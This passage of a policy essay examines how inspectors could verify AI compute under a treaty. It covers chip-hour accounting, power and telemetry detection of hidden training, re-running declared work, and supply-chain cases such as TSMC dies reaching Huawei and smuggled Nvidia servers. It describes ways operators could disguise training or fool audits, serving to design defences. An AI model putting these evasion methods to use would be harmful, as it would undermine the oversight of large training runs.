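If every operation took the same energy, inspectors could calculate the number of operations from the energy used, without guessing how busy the chips were. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a 16-bit operation on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. An 8-bit operation took as little as about 0.51 picojoules. An operator could therefore do the declared work with numbers that take little energy, let inspectors believe that they took more, and use the difference for hidden work.

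In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity. The hidden work, as a share of that capacity, could then be as much as

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16.

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip draws when idle. The total can exceed 1 because the A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The total is an upper bound that assumes the hidden operations only multiply zeros, which would be useless for training. If the hidden work had to use 16-bit numbers, as a serious training run probably would, the bound would be 0.66. In a demonstration, a run that hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity used the same total energy as an honest run.

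Kimpson and colleagues lowered the bound to 0.059 by adding conditions. Inspectors would have to re-run the declared work to learn its energy use, observe the chip's clock speed and rule out some idle states, and the hidden work would have to resemble one of two realistic AI calculations. Inspectors do not yet have a reliable way to observe the clock speed. The experiment also read energy use from a counter inside the chip, whereas real inspectors would need a meter outside it. Power draw alone is therefore a poor measure of how much computing took place.

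The third option is to look for a recognisable pattern:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose physical signature matches verified declared work.

The signature could be the way a chip's power draw or data traffic varies over time. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the power approach on one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. A sensor clamped around the power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, served a small language model or trained one. A detector trained only on the declared work was designed to flag anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the serving, typically within three seconds.

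The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate per chip, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate for a busy chip is very uncertain, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the test.

The method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every part of one hidden run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still recognised ordinary training, so a simple test would not have exposed the sabotage. Inspectors would have to watch the recording being made. They would also have to repeat it on several days, because a detector using a reference from about four minutes of serving on one day flagged 29 percent of the same kind of serving on other days.

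Inspectors could combine the first and third options. If an operator found a way to run the declared work more efficiently than the inspectors assumed, the new method might also change the signature.

### Re-running the declared work

All three options assume that the declared work really happened, but an operator could invent work to balance the account. The idea of checking training by repeating randomly chosen parts of it goes back at least to 2021, when Jia and colleagues published a method called proof-of-learning. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a way to verify compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring chips. The chips would log traces of their work, and the declared training would have to reproduce those traces.

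Baker and colleagues propose that the operator save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training between them, and check whether the result matches the second copy. For a model in use, they would re-run a random sample of customers' requests. These checks would run on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers guarded by both sides so that the inspectors could rely on the results and the operator could keep its secrets. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

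The sampling itself would take little compute. Suppose the operator of 100,000 chips reports 694,000 chip-hours of invented work in a year, enough to hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 0.08 percent of the site's total. If inspectors re-ran about 3,800 randomly chosen chip-hours, they would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one invented hour. A cluster of 100 chips could do this in less than two days, although parts of a very large run might need more chips at once.

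Exaggerated work is harder to catch than invented work. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to exaggerate:

- declare the same job twice, perhaps with small changes;
- submit code full of unnecessary operations that the chips never actually performed;
- declare answers from a large model that a much cheaper calculation could have predicted.

Inspectors could search for duplicates and require the model's intermediate results as well as its answers. Baker and colleagues think the unnecessary operations would be the hardest to detect. An operator might also write training code that merely copies a finished model hidden in the data. Checking the code and randomizing the order of the training data would make this harder, but researchers have done only limited testing of such defences.

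Rerunning honestly reported work may not give exactly the same result. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. To make reruns match more closely, the operator can record the random choices and the groups in which the chips processed requests. For models in use, it can also switch to whole-number arithmetic. In some training experiments, the differences between honest runs were small compared with the signs of cheating.

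### What an error of 1 percent could hide

A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. If the account is wrong by 1 percent, 8.76 million of them could be missing. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, this is enough for

8.76 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or nearly 13 times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. To keep the error below the limit,

error × chips × hours × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ < 10²⁴.

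For 100,000 chips and an account balanced once a year, the measurement error would have to be below 0.08 percent. Inspectors who can't reach that precision have to cover fewer chips or balance the account more often.

| Error of the account | Largest site with a yearly balance | Longest balance period for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 790 chips | 3 days |
| 3% | 2,600 chips | 10 days |
| 1% | 7,900 chips | 29 days |
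| 0.1% | 79,000 chips | 9½ months |

At these site sizes and periods, the error is as large as the limit. If the error is a standard deviation, like sigma-MUF at a plutonium plant, inspectors who want 95 percent detection with 5 percent false alarms would have to divide these figures by 3.3.

An error of 1 percent is optimistic. Baker and colleagues mention that when Meta trained Llama 3, the speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, apparently because of temperature. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy needed for the same operation differed by 2 to 3 percent among A100s of the same model. Neither figure includes the uncertainty about utilisation, which is much larger.

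Shorter accounting periods help less than the table suggests. A developer can save a half-trained model at the end of one month and continue training it the next, so a secret run can grow a little in every period. If the monthly errors were independent, many would cancel, and the error for the whole year would fall from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still above the limit. If the inspectors misjudged utilisation by the same 1 percent all year, the monthly errors would add up without cancelling. Dividing the campus into smaller accounts has the same weakness, because an operator can combine hidden work from several accounts.

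With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, every site size and period in the table would be a hundred times larger. An account accurate to 1 percent could then cover nearly 800,000 H100s for a year, more than Colossus 2 could power. Compute accounting therefore looks plausible for policing the largest training runs, which is roughly what Baker and colleagues designed it for. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it could support other checks at a large site but could not replace them.

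### Telling training from inference

A treaty that restricts only training might not require inspectors to identify every job. They could separate training from inference (the use of a finished model) and account in detail only for training. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that, in clouds whose users were not trying to hide anything, software had recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. The paper found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. Several studies have since tested detection on disguised training.

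*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used counters built into the chips, which report power draw, temperature, memory use and similar quantities once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a sensor clamped around a chip's power cable, where the operator's software cannot falsify the readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined what a meter for an entire data center could reveal, using only simulated data.

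| Study | Sample | Overall result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on 9 chip models | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false positives | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised five-second recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy on the ordinary recordings | 48–88% detected, or 98–100% with an extra test |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated five-minute recordings | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, 1% false alarms | 87% of runs detected within a day |

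All three studies allowed for an operator who disguises training, but each relied on measurements that the operator could not alter. Rahman and Tajdari assumed that nobody could tamper with the counters, which would require security features that chips do not yet have. The other two studies assumed that inspectors could protect their own meters.

The disguise that was hardest for the chip-level detectors to catch mixed short bursts of training that changes only a small part of the model with a lot of inference. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried, including this one, slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a cheat would need more chip-hours and leave a larger gap in the account.

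A whole data center is harder to monitor than one chip, but large training runs follow a regular cycle. Thousands of chips alternate in unison between computing and exchanging results, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. The simulated meter could track this cycle if it took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. Varying the amount of work in each step hid the cycle best, but in a small training experiment, this required 93 percent more computing to produce an equally good model.

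A battery between the chips and the meter could flatten the rhythm in power draw without slowing the training, and data centers may install such equipment anyway to protect the electricity grid. Some ordinary inference, such as processing large batches of documents, may have a similar rhythm and trigger a false alarm. Even a correct alarm does not show how large the training run is, and inspectors would still have to find that out because the draft treaty exempts runs below 10²² FLOP.

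Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.1 percent applies to half-minute readings. At a site where 100,000 chips ran only inference, about 3,100 would appear to be training at any moment. Over a year, these errors would add up to 27 million chip-hours, or nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors could subtract the expected false positives if the rate were stable, but an operator could change the rate by changing the mix of work.

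Network traffic might provide stronger evidence, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. Baker and colleagues propose devices that intercept this traffic and compare it with the declared work. They say that verifying from such data that a cluster did no other work is an open problem.

### Honest operators with inefficient software

The cautious assumptions that help inspectors catch a cheat also penalise an honest operator whose software is slow. Suppose an operator declares all the work done on 100,000 chips and runs them at 40 percent utilisation, while the inspectors assume 50 percent. The inspectors would calculate that the declared work needed only four-fifths of the year's chip-hours, leaving about 175 million unexplained. At the operator's actual speed, those chip-hours would be enough for 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the inspectors would appear to have discovered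 one of the largest training runs in the world.

A company may also sensibly accept low utilisation so that its model answers quickly, processing only a few requests at a time and leaving much of the chip's capacity unused. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors use a utilisation that good engineers achieve in practice, rather than a theoretical maximum, and help operators reach it. A government might object to helping a rival's companies in this way, although the gain is limited and the recipients could pay for the help. For the method based on power, a treaty could restrict how often developers repeat operations during training, but this would make training less efficient.

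Some gaps would remain, and inspectors need a way to handle them without accusing the operator. Baker and colleagues would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious chips or jobs more closely. When a nuclear account does not balance, the IAEA can ask for a new physical inventory. The nearest equivalent for compute is to re-run a much larger sample of the declared work. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off some chips during the investigation, which would be very expensive for an operator whose gap was caused only by slow software.

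### Protecting models and customers

Re-running a company's work requires access to its models, code and data. On a trusted cluster, a program could compare the re-run with the original and report only whether they matched, so no inspector would have to read the code. Inspectors could examine the meters' records on site under the operator's supervision, as the IAEA does with its own equipment. The operator could also open a random sample of the meters to check that they do not collect anything else.

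Physical measurements are less intrusive. Rahman and Tajdari point out that their counters never read a model's parameters or training data. But faster and more precise sensors can reveal more, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical measurements to reconstruct a model's design and even its parameters. An operator might therefore accept a slow meter for the whole building but refuse fast ones on every chip, even though the fast ones would make the account more accurate.

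Inspectors can only re-run customers' requests that somebody has stored, and these may contain medical records or government secrets. Storing the requests would cost about 0.01 percent as much as processing them. To protect privacy, companies could delete the data after a few days, or large customers could keep their own records and produce them when asked. Baker and colleagues also consider exempting small customers, who would only confirm what they had used. But small customers might not notice if the company answered them with a somewhat smaller model than it declared, and the company could use the saved chip-hours for something else.

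## Where accounting should begin, and the TSMC chips found in Huawei processors

Chip counts and chip-hour accounts both cover only declared chips, so someone has to decide at which stage of manufacture accounting should begin. The IAEA had to make the same decision for uranium, which goes through many stages between the mine and the reactor.

### Where the nuclear books open

A mill near the mine crushes the ore and extracts a powder called uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake. A conversion plant then dissolves the powder, purifies the solution and turns it into an oxide for reactor fuel or a compound for enrichment. The IAEA's model agreement of 1972 excludes mining and ore processing from safeguards (paragraph 33). Full accounting begins when the material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it (paragraph 34). For less refined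 material, a state has to report only imports, and exports to states without nuclear weapons, unless the material is for specifically non-nuclear purposes.

Accounting starts so late partly because natural uranium cannot be used directly in a bomb. The Canadian government's *The Application of Safeguards to Nuclear Exports* (1958), a secret paper for talks with the United States and Britain, makes this point and adds that producers of raw uranium should not bear the burden of safeguards alone. Canada still wanted to follow its exported uranium from mine concentrates through every later stage. Under the 1972 agreement, the agency must instead concentrate on stages with material from which weapons "could readily be made".

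The other reason is cost. In ore that is 0.1 percent uranium, a significant quantity (10 tonnes) is spread through 10,000 tonnes of rock, all of which would be expensive to weigh and sample. Even the legal starting point can be hard to measure, because it often falls in the middle of a conversion plant, just after purification. According to the IAEA's guide for designers of such plants, accounting there may not be "practical or economical", in which case it starts earlier, for example where the yellowcake enters. Paragraph 34 therefore sets the latest point at which accounting can begin.

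The agency has also changed its reading of the rule. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, accounting traditionally started at the output of conversion plants. In 2003 the agency moved the starting point earlier, to the purified solution inside the plants, which brought Canada's Blind River refinery under safeguards for the first time. The tens of thousands of drums of yellowcake stored there were still not counted until workers emptied them into the production line. By 2015 the agency was considering an even earlier starting point, because some mills advertised yellowcake pure enough for fuel and some states had exploited the weak controls on raw uranium.

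The additional protocol extended reporting to these early stages without requiring detailed accounts. A state with a protocol tells the agency where its uranium mines and concentration plants are, whether they are operating and how much they could produce. Inspectors may visit selected mines, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. They review the records with the mine's staff and may use satellite images, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Uranium* (2018). The protocol also requires quarterly reports on exports of specified nuclear equipment.

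### How TSMC dies reached Huawei

Making an AI chip also takes many steps. A lithography machine prints circuit patterns on a silicon wafer about 30 centimetres across. The wafer holds dozens of identical rectangles called dies, and the manufacturer tests each one before or after cutting them apart. A packaging plant then joins one or more working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Other companies mount the finished chips in servers.

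The Taiwanese company TSMC is the leading foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. US export controls bar it from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, a Chinese electronics company. According to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024), the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's best AI processors in October 2024 and found an Ascend 910B die that TSMC had made.

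Reports differ on what prompted TSMC to alert the US authorities, though both could be true. Bicheno (2024), in *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip*, cites a Reuters report that TSMC informed them after hearing from TechInsights. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, cites a Financial Times report that TSMC went to the US Commerce Department after receiving an order for a chip similar to the 910B. TSMC stopped supplying the customer, the Chinese company Sophgo, whose dies matched the one in Huawei's processor, according to Chinascope's summary of a French radio report.

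By then most of the dies had probably left TSMC. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, cited government officials who said that TSMC had made more than 2 million of them and that Huawei had them all. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes CSIS's calculation that this was enough for 1 million of the newer Ascend 910C, which uses two dies. MEXC's *Huawei allegedly smuggled 2.9 million TSMC dies through an intermediary* puts the total at 2.9 million dies. Notebookcheck describes this as enough for nearly 3 million chips, but it would make only about half that many 910Cs.

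If a 910C has four-fifths of the computing power of an H100, a million of them equal 800,000 H100s and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than four days. The two estimates differ by 900,000 dies, enough to make chips equal to another 360,000 H100s. That is nearly four times the number needed to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Nobody outside the companies could determine the number of dies from public records, because the evidence came from a dismantled processor and unnamed officials.

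The US government responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Its central provision covers advanced logic chips, which do calculations rather than store data. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), foundries and packaging companies must presume that such a chip is a controlled data-center chip unless its designer is approved or authorised, or they can show otherwise. Under such a rule, Sophgo's description of its own product would not have been enough.

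It then became unclear whether the rule applied. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, published in August 2026, reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the foundry rule. Morrison Foerster writes that the announcement concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate worldwide licensing scheme issued the same month as the foundry rule, but left doubt about related provisions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, complained in a letter that TSMC might still be able to export unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. In November 2026, the Commerce Department narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption.

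### What inspectors could count

An accounting system could begin at any of six stages. Most of the supplier numbers below come from the notes on chip production in a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Starting point | Main producers | Identity of each unit | Losses to explain | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | One for the most advanced type | Serial number | Almost none | What the machines print |
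| Processed wafers | TSMC, about 90% of the most advanced logic chips | Number marked on the wafer | Broken or rejected wafers | How many dies work and who gets them |
| Tested dies | The same foundries, plus testing companies | Position on the wafer, or a number stored in the die | Failed dies | Working dies recorded as scrap |
| High-bandwidth memory | Two or three | Number stored in the stack | Failed stacks | Chips with other memory, and old stocks |
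| Packaged chips | Foundries and specialist packaging companies | Serial number, sometimes a secret key | Failed packages | Dies that somebody packages elsewhere |
| Servers | Many | Serial number | Few | Loose chips and undeclared assembly |

**Lithography machines** are the easiest to count. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that foundries use for the most advanced chips, and each is the size of a bus. But the number of machines shows only how many chips a plant could produce, not how many of them are AI chips, because the same machines also print phone chips. Foundries can also make 7-nanometre chips, such as the Huawei dies, with older types of machine. The notes to the draft treaty nevertheless recommend stricter limits on selling machines than on selling chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a factory keeps producing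 more.

Counting processed wafers gives inspectors an upper limit on the number of dies. According to an estimate in the notes, only two or three plants can run the 5-nanometre process used for most AI chips, so a small resident team might be able to watch them all. However, inspectors would also have to distinguish wafers of AI chips from wafers of phone chips, and a wafer count does not show how many of the dies work.

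With **tested dies**, the main problem is yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose a foundry processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 large dies each. If 70 percent work, it has 420,000 good dies. By reporting a yield of 68 percent, it could hide 12,000 of them. If each die makes one H100, that is over 12 times the 960 needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. The two-point difference would not look suspicious, since yields vary from batch to batch.

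This resembles the hold-up at Tokai, but a failed die is a solid object that inspectors can ask to see. The foundry in the example would report 192,000 failures but have only 180,000 failed dies. If every die carried its own number and the foundry kept its scrap, inspectors could ask for about 48 randomly chosen failures and have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. They would also have to test the dies they were shown, in case the foundry had left working ones in the scrap to collect later. Manufacturers also switch off the faulty part of some dies and sell them as slower products, so the books would need a category for these.

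**High-bandwidth memory** is a useful cross-check because a buyer with far more memory than its declared processors need may have undeclared ones. Huawei's memory purchases would have been a clue. The Huawei 910C that TechInsights analysed contained older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies. CSIS thought Huawei had probably bought enough of it legally, because news of a planned US ban leaked in August 2024 and the ban took effect only in December. A memory account that began with the ban would have missed that stockpile.

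**Packaged chips** are the most convenient units because their performance is known by that stage. Starting with **servers** would cut the number of items further, often to an eighth, but many companies can assemble servers, and a chip that never went into a declared server would never be recorded.

### Which account would have revealed the dies

TSMC's own account would have balanced. If it made 2 million good dies and shipped them all to Sophgo, its books would show none left and inspectors would find none. An account of lithography machines or wafers would also have balanced, because the dies left the factory in an ordinary, invoiced sale.

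The discrepancy would have appeared in the next account. Sophgo would have had to show inspectors the dies or say where it had sent them. An empty storeroom would have produced a MUF of 2 million dies, and sales to invented customers would not have matched any customer's receipts. Accounts that started with packaged chips could not have revealed the discrepancy, because Huawei needed only loose dies, which would have been outside the accounts, like the drums at Blind River.

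The case therefore suggests that the tested die is the latest point at which accounting can safely begin. Machines, wafers and memory could come under lighter reporting, as uranium mines do. The draft treaty's notes go slightly further and suggest monitoring memory production, die fabrication and every later step, along with key inputs such as EUV machines.

Accounting that started early would also have needed frequent checks. Suppose the 2 million dies left TSMC at a steady rate over one year and inspectors visited Sophgo every three months. Up to 500,000 dies, enough for about 200,000 H100-equivalents, could have been diverted before the first visit. Inspectors would have done better to confirm each large delivery within days by comparing what TSMC shipped with what Sophgo received.

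They would also have needed access to Sophgo, and a Chinese company working for Huawei would have been unlikely to grant it. The draft treaty addresses this by letting members sell AI chips only to one another, so a buyer outside the system could not place the order. The US rule instead puts the burden on the foundry. This is easier to introduce because it needs no inspectors abroad, but it relies on checking who the customer claims to be and does not track the dies.

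Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips have fewer manufacturers than any controlled nuclear good, which is a fair reason to think that production is easy to watch. But having few producers does little to show where dies go after they are made, even if it makes them easier to count, because every producer has many customers, and those customers have customers of their own. These dies ended up in Huawei processors even though a single manufacturer, in the most concentrated part of the chain, made all of them. Accounting that starts at the factory would also miss chips already in circulation, which somebody would have to register separately.

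### Which chips count as AI chips

Accounting for AI chips at the factory requires a rule for excluding the processors used in phones and cars. According to the notes to the draft treaty, AI chips are easy to recognise at present, mainly by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which is most of the work a neural network does.

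The Huawei case suggests that accounting should start with the bare die, but the memory test is of little use at that stage because no memory has been attached yet. Inspectors would have to check the design for matrix circuits and for the connections where memory will go. The foundry has the layout because it needs it to print the die, but the designer may consider it a trade secret. An inspector could perhaps examine the layout at the foundry without taking a copy, much as the IAEA examines sensitive design information on a state's own premises.

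Companies could also design around a definition by using ordinary memory, or by splitting a large processor into several small dies that each fall below a limit. The 910C already combines two dies, so a limit applied to each die separately would count only half of its performance. Counting the total performance that a set of dies could deliver, in H100-equivalents, would avoid this problem, though somebody would still have to estimate how many dies go into each package.

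Paragraph 34 of the nuclear agreement is a good precedent because it bases full accounting on what the material is suitable for, regardless of the owner's plans. The US presumption has a similar effect, since a vague or false description does not exempt an advanced chip from control. The presumption burdens honest designers of other advanced chips, who must get approval or prove what their product is. For dies that are plainly phone processors, a foundry could report totals and let inspectors check a few designs.

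### Chips made in China

The most serious objection to a system built on TSMC is that China has its own foundries. Dies from SMIC, the largest of them, would never appear in Taiwanese accounts. If China joined an agreement, SMIC's plants would become additional material balance areas, and inspectors would count their dies in the same way. If China did not join, the accounts would not cover SMIC's dies, even if they were perfect everywhere else.

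How much this matters depends on the limit. At four-fifths of an H100 each, about 1,200 Ascend 910Cs could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and 120,000 could reach 10²⁶. At two dies per chip, they would need 2,400 and 240,000 good dies. If a wafer again has room for 60 dies, a foundry with a yield of 20 percent would get 12 good ones from each wafer, so it would need 200 wafers for the lower limit and 20,000 for the higher. At 60 percent, it would need about 67 and 6,700. A plant processing 5,000 such wafers a month could supply the dies for 120,000 chips in four months at the lower yield and in about six weeks at the higher one.

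The evidence from Huawei's processors suggests that Chinese production was well short of demand for a time. Bloomberg Law took the 910B discovery as a sign that China was still struggling to make enough advanced chips reliably. TechInsights (2025) completed its first analyses of the 910C in August 2025 and found that the dies were still TSMC's. TSMC said they were the type analysed in October 2024, not newer ones, which is consistent with Huawei drawing on a stockpile. Notebookcheck reported that SMIC was having trouble with its 7-nanometre yields. But this evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and a foundry's yield normally improves with practice.

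An incomplete system could still limit Chinese output by accounting for what the foundries import. Lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory come from very few suppliers, and the 910C needed South Korean memory even though Huawei already had the dies. This would work only until Chinese suppliers could replace the imports. Such controls would be too weak for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a few hundred wafers are enough to exceed it, and no export control is likely to stop a country with working foundries from producing that many. With a limit of 10²⁶, the controls could gain time, but an agreement meant to last for decades would need to include China's foundries.

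## Nvidia chips smuggled to China

The dies that reached Huawei went missing before they were made into finished chips, but finished chips go missing too. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers order them for a buyer in a country where the sale is legal and then send them on. This is the closest AI equivalent to the diversion of nuclear material. The chips have serial numbers and recorded locations, but they are not at those locations. No international body keeps accounts of them, but sellers and the US Commerce Department carry out inspections much like the IAEA's, and smugglers have had to find ways to pass them.

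### How many chips have gone

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in October 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) compares their combined computing power to that of one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. If each chip counts as one H100, together they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a week.

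Such a figure can only be estimated. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips*, told Tavenner that indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have used these reports to build statistical models that estimate the total. The result depends heavily on how much smuggling has gone undetected. If the known schemes accounted for 100,000 chips, for example, the total would be 200,000 with half of all smuggling undetected and 1 million with 90 percent undetected. A single number such as 450,000 is therefore only a rough guide.

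Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. This estimate doesn't help to check the other figure, because it includes chips used remotely, which can stay where their owners declared them.

These estimates extrapolate from the smugglers who were caught, which is a much weaker method than checking physical inventory against records.

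### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. But on 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He still had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers were not responsible, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

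Senators pressed hardest on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent out to Chinese customers. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into the company, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. But Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, after inspections of its data centers suggested that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look at some of the boxes.

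The hearing did not establish how many chips had been diverted. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers that number the most important thing the hearings could have established, and found Huang's answers on Megaspeed evasive. In a private interview two days before the hearing, Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

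Nvidia's sales records could not have accounted for all of Megaspeed's chips. Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia had cut it off, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. McGuire writes that other Nvidia customers supplied it. Nvidia's books could therefore accurately show no sales to Megaspeed in those months. Finding the chips would require records of Megaspeed's own stock, including receipts from every supplier. The company has now announced an audit of its stock to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Under IAEA rules, inspectors would then check the result.

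### The Supermicro servers

In one unusually well-documented case, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. Wally Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Steven Chang managed the Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker. The account below comes mainly from the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

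Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang, working with brokers who had customers in China, directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm to order the servers. False documents named the firm, identified in the charges only as "Company-1", as the end user. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its site in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

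Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, at least $510 million worth went to China. Prosecutors gave the scale in dollars, so the number of chips has to be estimated. The 2025 draft treaty implies a price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. At that price, $510 million would buy roughly 16,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days. The true number was probably lower, because some of the servers held newer and more expensive chips.

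Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

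For the inspections, the group allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers that looked like Supermicro's but did not work. Some stood in a warehouse for a Supermicro audit in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attaching them to the dummies. The August audit probably did not expose the dummies, since the group used the same ones again.

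Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to break export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but the claims about Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

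When prosecutors announced the charges, they did not say how they had first learned of the scheme. They disclosed more about a separate case in Texas. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) states that agents received information in May 2025 about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, an undercover agent and others saw people there replacing Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", apparently an invented company. Export papers described the chips as "adapters". After the government detained the chips, one conspirator offered $1 million for their release but wanted them inspected first, and six people came to inspect them.

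### Which checks would have exposed it

The IAEA's list of ways to hide a diversion includes false records, dummy items and borrowed items. The Supermicro charges describe the first two.

| Method | At a nuclear plant | In the Supermicro charges | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False records | Overstated shipments | False end-user papers and leases | Visit to the leased data center |
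| Dummy items | Dummy fuel assemblies | Replica servers with swapped stickers | Switching on a random sample |
| Borrowed items | Fuel from a neighbouring reactor | None alleged | Inspecting all sites at once |

Smugglers had little reason to borrow working servers because they could build replicas. The IAEA's other standard checks, which track material as it moves between locations, would have been less useful here than one might expect.

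One of these is the shipper/receiver comparison. Company-1 actually received all the servers that Supermicro sent it, so the difference was zero.

Transit matching is a similar check between states. When nuclear material crosses a border, the sending and receiving states each report it, and the IAEA pairs the two reports. If a shipment has no matching receipt, the IAEA asks about it. In the Supermicro case, the reports on deliveries to Company-1 would have matched, and nobody would have reported the last leg to China at either end. An honest report from the Chinese importer would have shown a receipt with no matching shipment, but only if China had been part of the system.

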